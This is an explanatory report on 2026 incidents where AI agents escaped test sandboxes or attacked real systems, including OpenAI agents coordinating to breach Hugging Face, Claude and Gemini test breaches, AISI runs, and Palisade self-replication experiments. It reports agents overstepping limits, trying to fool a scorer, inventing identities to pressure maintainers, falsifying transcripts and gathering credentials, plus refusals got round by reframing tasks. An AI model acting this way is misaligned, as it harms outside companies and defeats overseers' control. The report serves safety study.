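That evening, an agent that had judged its task impossible started a new message board in the rebuilt Artifactory and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in total, so most never used the board.

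The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It had others recruit agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments likely to ruin their chances on their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

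The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published signing keys by the end of 13 July.

The board lowered the skill each attacker needed, because once one agent discovered a flaw, hundreds could use it. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that an agent running the research model had found, and used it to run code on a Hugging Face machine. A test that scores each agent separately would therefore underestimate what a group can do.

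### From one exposed credential to several clusters

On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes and gained full control of the virtual machines underneath. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent from reaching the internet, but it got around them by exploiting another flaw in Artifactory. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put online without requiring a login. This gave them a more convenient machine on the internet to work from. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

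The agents turned to Hugging Face next because they inferred that it might hold material about their test. Some tried to create accounts there, apparently without success. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The credentials gave access to the accounts of ordinary users with permission to upload data.

Early on 11 July, an agent used a previously unknown flaw in the way Hugging Face processes datasets to obtain internal files, including credentials for its live systems. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined in. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part in the attack.

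That afternoon, an agent used a second unknown flaw to run its own commands on a production worker, a server that processes datasets for Hugging Face's live service. The agents eventually ran code on 41 such workers. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine, collected more credentials there, and moved into clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together. They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

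The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, and collected credentials for databases, cloud storage, the internal network and the staff messaging system. On 13 July, an agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never went into use.

The attack ended in two stages. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not establish which one. On 13 July, Hugging Face revoked the credentials and locked out the remaining agents.

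### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data.

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 13 July, they had used another previously unknown flaw to obtain administrator credentials for Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. The same day, other agents used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine running Artifactory.

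A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

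### What the agents were after

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* accordingly said that the agents had broken in to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report also treats the episode as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and says that the agents were looking for solutions online.

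Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had the answers, because they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of starting the board. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.

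The evidence comes partly from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. Most had several motives. The AI system that classified them, when asked to pick one main motive for each agent, chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

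Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, so the percentages are uncertain. The order of events is better evidence of motive, because agents that already had their flags had little reason to steal them.

OpenAI's position had also changed by August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published with the technical report, says that most of the agents already had the correct flag but kept going because they thought it was not enough. The two accounts still differ in emphasis, but in both the agents were trying to pass a test. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so those with the correct flag could have submitted it and received full marks.

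No person directed the attack, and the instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw, so this was not misuse. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on, so they had not simply failed to notice the limits of their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked application because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

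Loss of control is the better description, because for 11 days after these agents got back onto the internet, OpenAI did not know what they were doing. The description is imperfect, though, because OpenAI could stop them fairly quickly once it understood.

The episode also bears on the argument that an AI with almost any goal may find it useful to escape and gather resources. These agents were trying to get a good mark in a test, and along the way they gained administrator rights, credentials and the use of other people's machines. OpenAI reports that some stopped considering their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the group. Until July the argument rested largely on hypothetical cases, such as the programming assistant that hacks computers to run copies of itself. The real agents did far less, but they started gathering resources without anyone telling them to.

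### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Their assignment covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their material dates from 7 July or later. The assignment did not cover the training runs in May, the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's response. They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

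OpenAI estimated that the investigation's first set of about 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators estimated that the final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as anyone could tell, only in small experiments.

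METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Their account of who did what is fairly solid, since they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, but their account of motives relies much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

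### One set of skills and three partial results

The agents achieved the milder form of containment escape, reaching the internet and other companies' systems while still running on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI's technical report describes no copying of weights, and mentions weights only when explaining how the company secured them afterwards. It is unclear whether the administrator access of 19 July would have let the agents reach any weights.

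The agents' attack harmed an outside company. Hugging Face lost private code and data and had to replace credentials and secure its systems again. However, it does not operate critical infrastructure, as a water utility does. The agents needed no knowledge of physical equipment, and the episode does not show whether they could have operated a pump or a circuit breaker.

OpenAI describes no deliberate destruction either. The closest thing to it was an outage of OpenAI's own package service on 4 July, which was a side effect of heavy use. But at least one agent held a key that would have let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It decided against this on ethical grounds, though it continued to look around with stolen credentials. A person directing similar agents to do damage would have tried to cause it, though Hugging Face's defences might have stopped them.

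The agents also acquired power in the sense used here. They had administrator rights at two companies and access to accounts on four other services, which seem to include the hijacked application on Modal. OpenAI reports no theft of money. The agents used the machines they took over to run commands, relay traffic and store files, but there is no report that they ran copies of the model there. They therefore never had to find their own hardware, a need that later forecasts of self-sustaining AI agents have to address. The agents lost most of what they had gained at Hugging Face when the company revoked its credentials.

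The agents used the same skills to get out of the sandbox, into Hugging Face and onto other people's machines: finding flaws, using credentials, escalating privileges and moving laterally. This is evidence against the idea that the dangers require separate skills, at least up to the point the agents reached. It provides little evidence about whether those skills would be enough for later steps, such as running stolen weights, laundering money or wrecking a pump.

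The episode also bears on whether these harms can be controlled separately. The agents had to escape before they could do anything to Hugging Face, so a sandbox that contained them would also have prevented the theft of data and the seizure of machines. Hugging Face's decision to lock the agents out protected only Hugging Face, and agents were still at work inside OpenAI's network six days later.

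### Weak walls or skilled agents

A sceptic could say that poor security made the attack easy. OpenAI let thousands of agents share an internet-connected service. Somebody had published working Hugging Face credentials, and somebody else had put an application online without a login. OpenAI's staff saw agents scanning the network in June and let the test continue. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* also mentions alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

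OpenAI's findings support part of this. The company estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Both are estimates made in hindsight by the company that ran the test. The second covers only whether the models attempt an attack, not how well they would carry it out.

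There is also reason to be wary of the opposite story, because a company that sells powerful models looks better if its agents were brilliant than if its staff were careless. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The announcement credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. But according to the August timeline, Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents.

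Lax security does not easily explain the zero-days, however. OpenAI describes at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and two in Hugging Face's systems, and says that JFrog helped to reproduce the Artifactory flaws and test the fixes. Finding flaws that the software's makers have missed takes skill. In early July, OpenAI closed the route it knew about, and the agents found others within days. If an exposed credential or one bad setting had been the whole explanation, that repair should have held for longer.

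The attack on Hugging Face depended on both exposed credentials and two unknown flaws. The agents needed an account to upload data and had apparently failed to create their own, so they used exposed credentials. These gave them only an ordinary user's access, and they needed the two flaws to reach the company's servers.

How much skill this took is uncertain. The agents made an enormous number of attempts, some lasting several days, and any agent could use what another had discovered. A human team with that much time and labour might also have found the flaws. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot tell how difficult the agents' milestones were without further experiments. OpenAI calls the systems its agents broke into "hardened", which may overstate their security, since Irregular later found that even GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The harm to a company is much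 the same, though, whether an intruder gets in through skill or through thousands of attempts.

Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, and OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring. A sandbox needs several independent barriers to contain an agent that finds a previously unknown flaw. In this case, the agents repeatedly got through a single barrier, a service connected to the internet.

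In a smaller case in October 2026, WorkOS, which supplies login software to other businesses, was breached, reportedly by a researcher's agent that had left its sandbox. If that is right, an agent can escape and harm an outside company without help from hundreds of others. A breach at a login software supplier is also worrying because an intruder who gets far enough in may be able to reach the supplier's customers.

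## Attacks without an escape: tests that had access to the internet

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to get past both their sandbox and the company's defences. In several other tests in 2026, the models already had internet access, either by mistake or on purpose. Models in these tests also broke into real companies, and one published malicious software that ran on strangers' computers.

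### Open connections in Irregular's tests

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests the hacking skills of AI models for their developers before the models are released. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and, as in ExploitGym, bring back a flag. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular typically tells the model that it is in a safe test environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal.

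Some of the machines in these tests had internet access, although the models had been told they had none. Anthropic discovered this in late July, when it reviewed its records in response to the news from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic attributes the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had run the models with their usual safety training, but without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its products.

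Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in their exercise happened to share its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real did not lead Claude to stop in any of the four runs.

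In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and expected the fictional company to install it. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register, and at one point it tried several ways to get money to pay for a phone number, all of which failed. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to get further into the security company's systems.

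Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and it never went back to the question.

In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

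Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were told to attack and given false information about where they were. That seems right for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising a real company. Anthropic also notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

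Other developers had the same trouble. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models, also in a test at Irregular, had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Google's case came to light in September. Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) reports a statement to AFP by Heather Adkins, the company's vice president of security engineering, that Gemini had guessed credentials for websites it thought were part of the test. This happened in May and affected three organisations, and according to Adkins the model stopped each time. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) adds that Irregular traced the case to the same problem as the incidents with Anthropic's and Meta's models. Google says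 that a bug had given the agents internet access, so TechRadar's headline is wrong to claim that they "broke containment".

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to a single scenario, in which the model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a company's production database. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents, so the open internet connection was probably a common cause of damage in more than one exercise. Irregular also argues that the website with the unlucky name was so poorly secured that most leading models could easily break into it, and that the incident therefore reveals little about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour.

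The argument works for capabilities. The models got most of what they took through weak passwords and exposed credentials, and Anthropic found no use of complex vulnerabilities. The argument works less well for behaviour, because Irregular had given the models the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed at those addresses.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In the last week of July, AISI ran a test in which it deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The test was meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI also had the cyber classifiers switched off. The agents had to break through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents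 could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what they could and could not do on the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or services without AISI's approval. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious attack was a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. A Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real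 people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the contents.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were milder. It used a GitHub credential that another agent had left in public, tried to get around account restrictions, and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup did not work.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only an alert person prevented harm. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to, as Scientific American also reports.

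Since GPT-5.6 Sol's actions all came from one run, Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs. That is 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent. When an agent starts by finding another's unfinished attack, its run is poor evidence of what the model would have done alone.

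It is also uncertain whether the agents believed they were dealing with real people. Inventing people to win over a reviewer looks like deliberate deception of a human, but a model might do the same if it thought GitHub was part of the range and the reviewer was a scripted character. AISI calls the evidence mixed, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a similar admission from AISI's technical report.

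### Forty agents and ten problems that did not exist

The tests at Irregular and AISI were tests of hacking. But in October 2026, agents attacked a website when the safety company Trajectory Labs gave them a task unrelated to hacking.

The website belonged to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Trajectory Labs wanted to see whether its agents would turn to unauthorised methods, so it gave them an impossible task. It asked for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that it had made up, ten of them according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, and repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and left its built-in safeguards on. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch AI has not independently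 verified which models took part.

On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's site for administrators' credentials and the private records of FrontierMath tests. (Punto Informatico gives the number of agents as 80, perhaps for the whole experiment.) Epoch AI noticed, set up a decoy, and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the hotline received 487 messages. Some of the agents posed as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs learned of the attack from the agents' transcripts and informed Epoch AI the next morning.

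The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents realised this and found their way back to the original. Trajectory Labs closed one route after another, but the agents found others. At the last barrier, an agent retrieved only public pages. From 26 October Epoch AI took part knowingly, and the agents sent its decoy more than 65,000 further requests. They also set up a message board in a shared store of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

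Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) confirms that the agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs says it never asked for intrusion or impersonation. It concedes that it should have gotten Epoch AI's permission first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

On 20 October the agents had access to the site, which is open to anyone, and failed to get past its defences. On 23 October they reached a site that Trajectory Labs had tried to close off. This was a small containment escape in the sense used here, though they found nothing private there. The agents behaved much the same way on both days, but only the second day involved an escape, because the researchers had added a barrier in between.

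Claims about attacks on governments need the same check. The research company Transluce described attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian and an American government website, according to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on Reuters. The attempts failed, and Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI. OpenAI mentioned only reports that its models had tried to access publicly available information on Canadian sites. Guessing a password is an attempt to get past a barrier, unlike reading a public page. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's later notices to more than 100 organisations and to the case of the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither a notice from OpenAI nor an agent's presence on a government website is enough evidence of a break-in, because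 neither shows that the agent got past a login.

### Being able to attack and being disposed to

A model's ability to attack is what it can do when it tries, and its disposition is how likely it is to try without being asked or after being told not to. Cyber ranges measure ability, because they test how far a model gets when told to attack. The breaches at Irregular required little ability by the standards of 2026. All three Claude models had enough, but they differed in what they did once the target looked real.

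When people misuse a model, they supply the intention, so the model's ability matters most. A model needs both the ability and the disposition to attack on its own initiative. OpenAI's plan for GPT-6 Astra reflects this difference by listing malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways to severe harm.

A test that counts only completed attacks may not distinguish a model's ability to attack from its disposition to do so. If one model completed an unauthorised attack in 27% of its runs and another in 6%, the first could be more willing to attack, more capable of it, or both.

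The first model looks more than four times as dangerous. But a model completes an attack only if it tries and then succeeds, so

P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries).

If both models tried to attack in 30% of their runs, and succeeded in 90% and 20% of those attempts respectively, they would produce exactly these figures, and the whole difference would be in ability. If both had succeeded every time they tried, the whole difference would be in how willing they were to try. A count of all attempts, including failed ones, would distinguish these cases, which the rate of completed attacks cannot do.

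There is some direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra's disposition. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, includes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Astra sometimes recognised that it might need approval, because it asked for permission, but it went ahead when it received none.

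OpenAI's own tests, described in the same system card, are more reassuring. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work.

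Both findings could be true, because Astra might overstep less often than its predecessor in ordinary work and still attack in some simulations. Even if Astra is better behaved, it could do more unauthorised damage than its predecessor if its hacking skill has grown faster than its restraint.

Mythos 5 published its package convinced that nobody real would install it, but 15 computers ran it. The false belief did not lessen the harm, but it makes the run weak evidence that the model is willing to harm real companies. The run is better evidence that the model settles doubts in whichever way lets it continue.

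### What pushes models towards attacking

Impossible tasks are common in these cases. Trajectory Labs set one on purpose. AISI did so by accident in some runs, where errors in the instructions led agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. According to the New York Times, Irregular sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores them on their techniques. Such tasks make misconduct more likely because a model that can finish its work honestly will often do so before trying anything else.

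Agents sometimes behave this way even when their task is possible. AISI found this in some runs where the agent had all it needed to solve the task as intended. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some of the agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack also had possible tasks.

The effect of pressure to persist is harder to judge. Trajectory Labs combined it with an impossible task, so its experiment can't show which mattered more. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on solvable and unsolvable versions of one task, with and without the order never to give up, and count the attempts to break in under each condition. Until then, it is reasonable to suspect that each strengthens the other's effect, because an agent ordered never to stop can't report failure and abandon an impossible task, so it has to keep looking for something it has not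 yet tried.

One kind of safeguard, the cyber classifier, limits what a model can do, whatever it is inclined to do. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in its three incidents, which is plausible, since they exist to stop hacking. But Trajectory Labs' agents attacked even with their built-in safeguards on, so this kind of protection evidently varies between products or kinds of attack.

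Clear instructions act on an agent's disposition instead. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope, and AISI admits that it never told its agents to avoid social engineering. Both will probably write better prompts now, but that will not be enough by itself. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew it was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. The OWASP Generative AI Security Project reviewed the quarter's incidents and concluded that restrictions in a prompt cannot reliably contain an agent (summarised in SC Media, 2026). It recommends isolating networks and limiting credentials.

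### How far the tests predict ordinary use

The breaches were rare. They occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If Anthropic's rate held in ordinary use, a million agent runs would include about 43 break-ins.

It probably does not hold, and the error could go either way. The true rate may be far lower, because most people never ask an agent to attack anything and the safeguards on public models are normally on. But Anthropic's total also includes all the runs in which Claude stayed inside the simulation and never came across a real company, which could make the rate too low. A more useful measure would be how often a model continues after it has reached a real system and recognised it as real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four such cases, which is not reassuring, although the sample is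 tiny.

AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but it may be missing cases. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed anything. If victims of an agent in ordinary use are equally unaware, few reports would reach AISI.

Professional hacking tools are an intermediate case, because security companies use AI agents to test their customers' real networks. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an agent that got through a misconfigured firewall and began to scan systems beyond the network it was working on. At Armadin, a start-up that builds such agents, one tried to break out of the virtual machine running a basic exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be on the host machine. Evan Peña, a co-founder, said that the company had to add rules of engagement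 and teach its agents not to look constantly for flags, since real networks have none. But one practitioner told Axios that the AI laboratories' "fear-mongering" was making his colleagues roll their eyes.

Peña's remark suggests that some of this behaviour is a habit from training on capture-the-flag games, which a company can correct with effort. The Trajectory Labs experiment is harder to explain that way, because its agents were looking for answers to mathematics problems on the open internet with their safeguards on. People use agents in much the same way every day. The problems were made up, but a user could easily ask for something that does not exist and tell the agent to keep trying. Irregular warns that companies which deploy agents without treating them as possible attackers may have too few controls in place. An agent doing ordinary office work usually has an internet connection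 and some credentials already, so it could do harm without escaping from anything.

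## Stealing or copying a model's weights

The agents that attacked Hugging Face never left OpenAI's servers, so the company could switch them off. A developer cannot do this to a model whose weights are on someone else's hardware. An outside group could steal the weights by breaking into the laboratory, or the model could copy them out itself. OpenAI reported no copying of weights in July 2026, so the evidence on this more serious form of escape comes mostly from experiments.

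### Two thieves after the same file

An outside group has to go through the usual stages of an intrusion to reach the model at Tarn, the invented engineering firm. The model starts inside the network, but this advantage is limited because a model normally can't read its own weights. A separate program loads the weights and uses them to calculate the model's output, while the model only receives and produces text. The model gets access to its weights if its developer gives it work on the machines that store them, such as repairing servers or helping to train a successor. It may then have credentials that an outsider would need weeks to steal, and moving large files may be part of its job.

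The model is also at a disadvantage because its reasoning and commands pass through the developer's computers, where staff or another model can read them, while an outside group can plan in private.

| Barrier | Outside group | Model copying itself |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | Needs a flaw, a credential or an employee's help | Already runs there, perhaps in a sandbox |
| Permission to read the weights | Has to steal it | May have it for its work |
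| Limits on outgoing data | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| Weights on isolated hardware | Needs physical access or an insider | Needs a person to carry them out |
| Monitoring | Covers the group's actions on the network | Can also cover the model's written reasoning |
| Running the weights afterwards | May already have the hardware | Has to find hardware, and a way to pay for it or take it over |

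The last row matters because a state with its own datacentres has nearly completed the theft once it has the file, but a model that copies its own weights can't use the copy until somebody or something runs it.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary used to discuss protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary hacking, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, planting a spy among job applicants and armed break-ins.

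RAND concentrated on weights because they contain most of the value produced by the expensive process of developing a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which they might infer from the weights.

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

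- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easy.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

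Each level adds to the measures of the one below. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL3, even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so administrator rights on a machine alone are not enough to read the weights. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in use for customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what AI datacentres must do to reach that level.

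The levels describe human attackers, so it is not obvious where a model belongs. SL3 seems the closest, because it is the lowest level that covers insiders. Under SL3, defenders should also assume that an attacker may have zero-days or may have studied the system for longer than its developers. This fits the July agents fairly well, since they found several zero-days. But the typical insider is one employee who cannot work around the clock, so a laboratory that is ready for an insider may still be poorly prepared for hundreds of agents that share their discoveries.

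It is harder to establish how close the laboratories are to these levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 50 experts in July 2025. Participants thought that security at the leading AI companies had not kept up with the value of their weights, and that many still protected themselves more like universities or start-ups. They considered it unacceptable for a laboratory to learn of an intrusion only afterwards or from someone else. The events of July 2026 suggest that their concern was justified, since Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says it has since secured its weights further.

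Weights have already leaked without any hacking. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral. In both, people who had received the weights legitimately seem to have passed them on. These leaks are little evidence of how hard it is to break into a laboratory, but they support RAND's advice to keep few copies and give few people access. The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

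### Testing the steps one at a time

AISI built a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself. The evaluations cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, the model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

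A model would succeed in copying itself in fewer than 60% of attempts, because it would have to complete every step in sequence without being detected. If there were four steps and the model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). In the tests, the steps varied in difficulty. Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine. The tasks were also simplified, and AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

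In RepliBench's original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would solve about half of such tasks, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. This scoring is sensible when a model can fail nine times without anyone noticing, but it greatly overstates the chance of success when the first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

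### A model that broke in and started a copy

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the steps in one test in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts on one server and is given a single instruction to break into another and install a working copy of a model there. The agent has to find a flaw in a web application, obtain a credential, take full control of the machine, transfer the weights and start the software that runs them. The attempt succeeds if the copy answers questions.

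The results in the table leave out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also started a working copy in 33% of its runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. Refusals greatly reduce some models' success rates. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times and succeeded in only 7% of all runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and Air and colleagues could get around them by presenting the task as a hacking exercise or a safety test.

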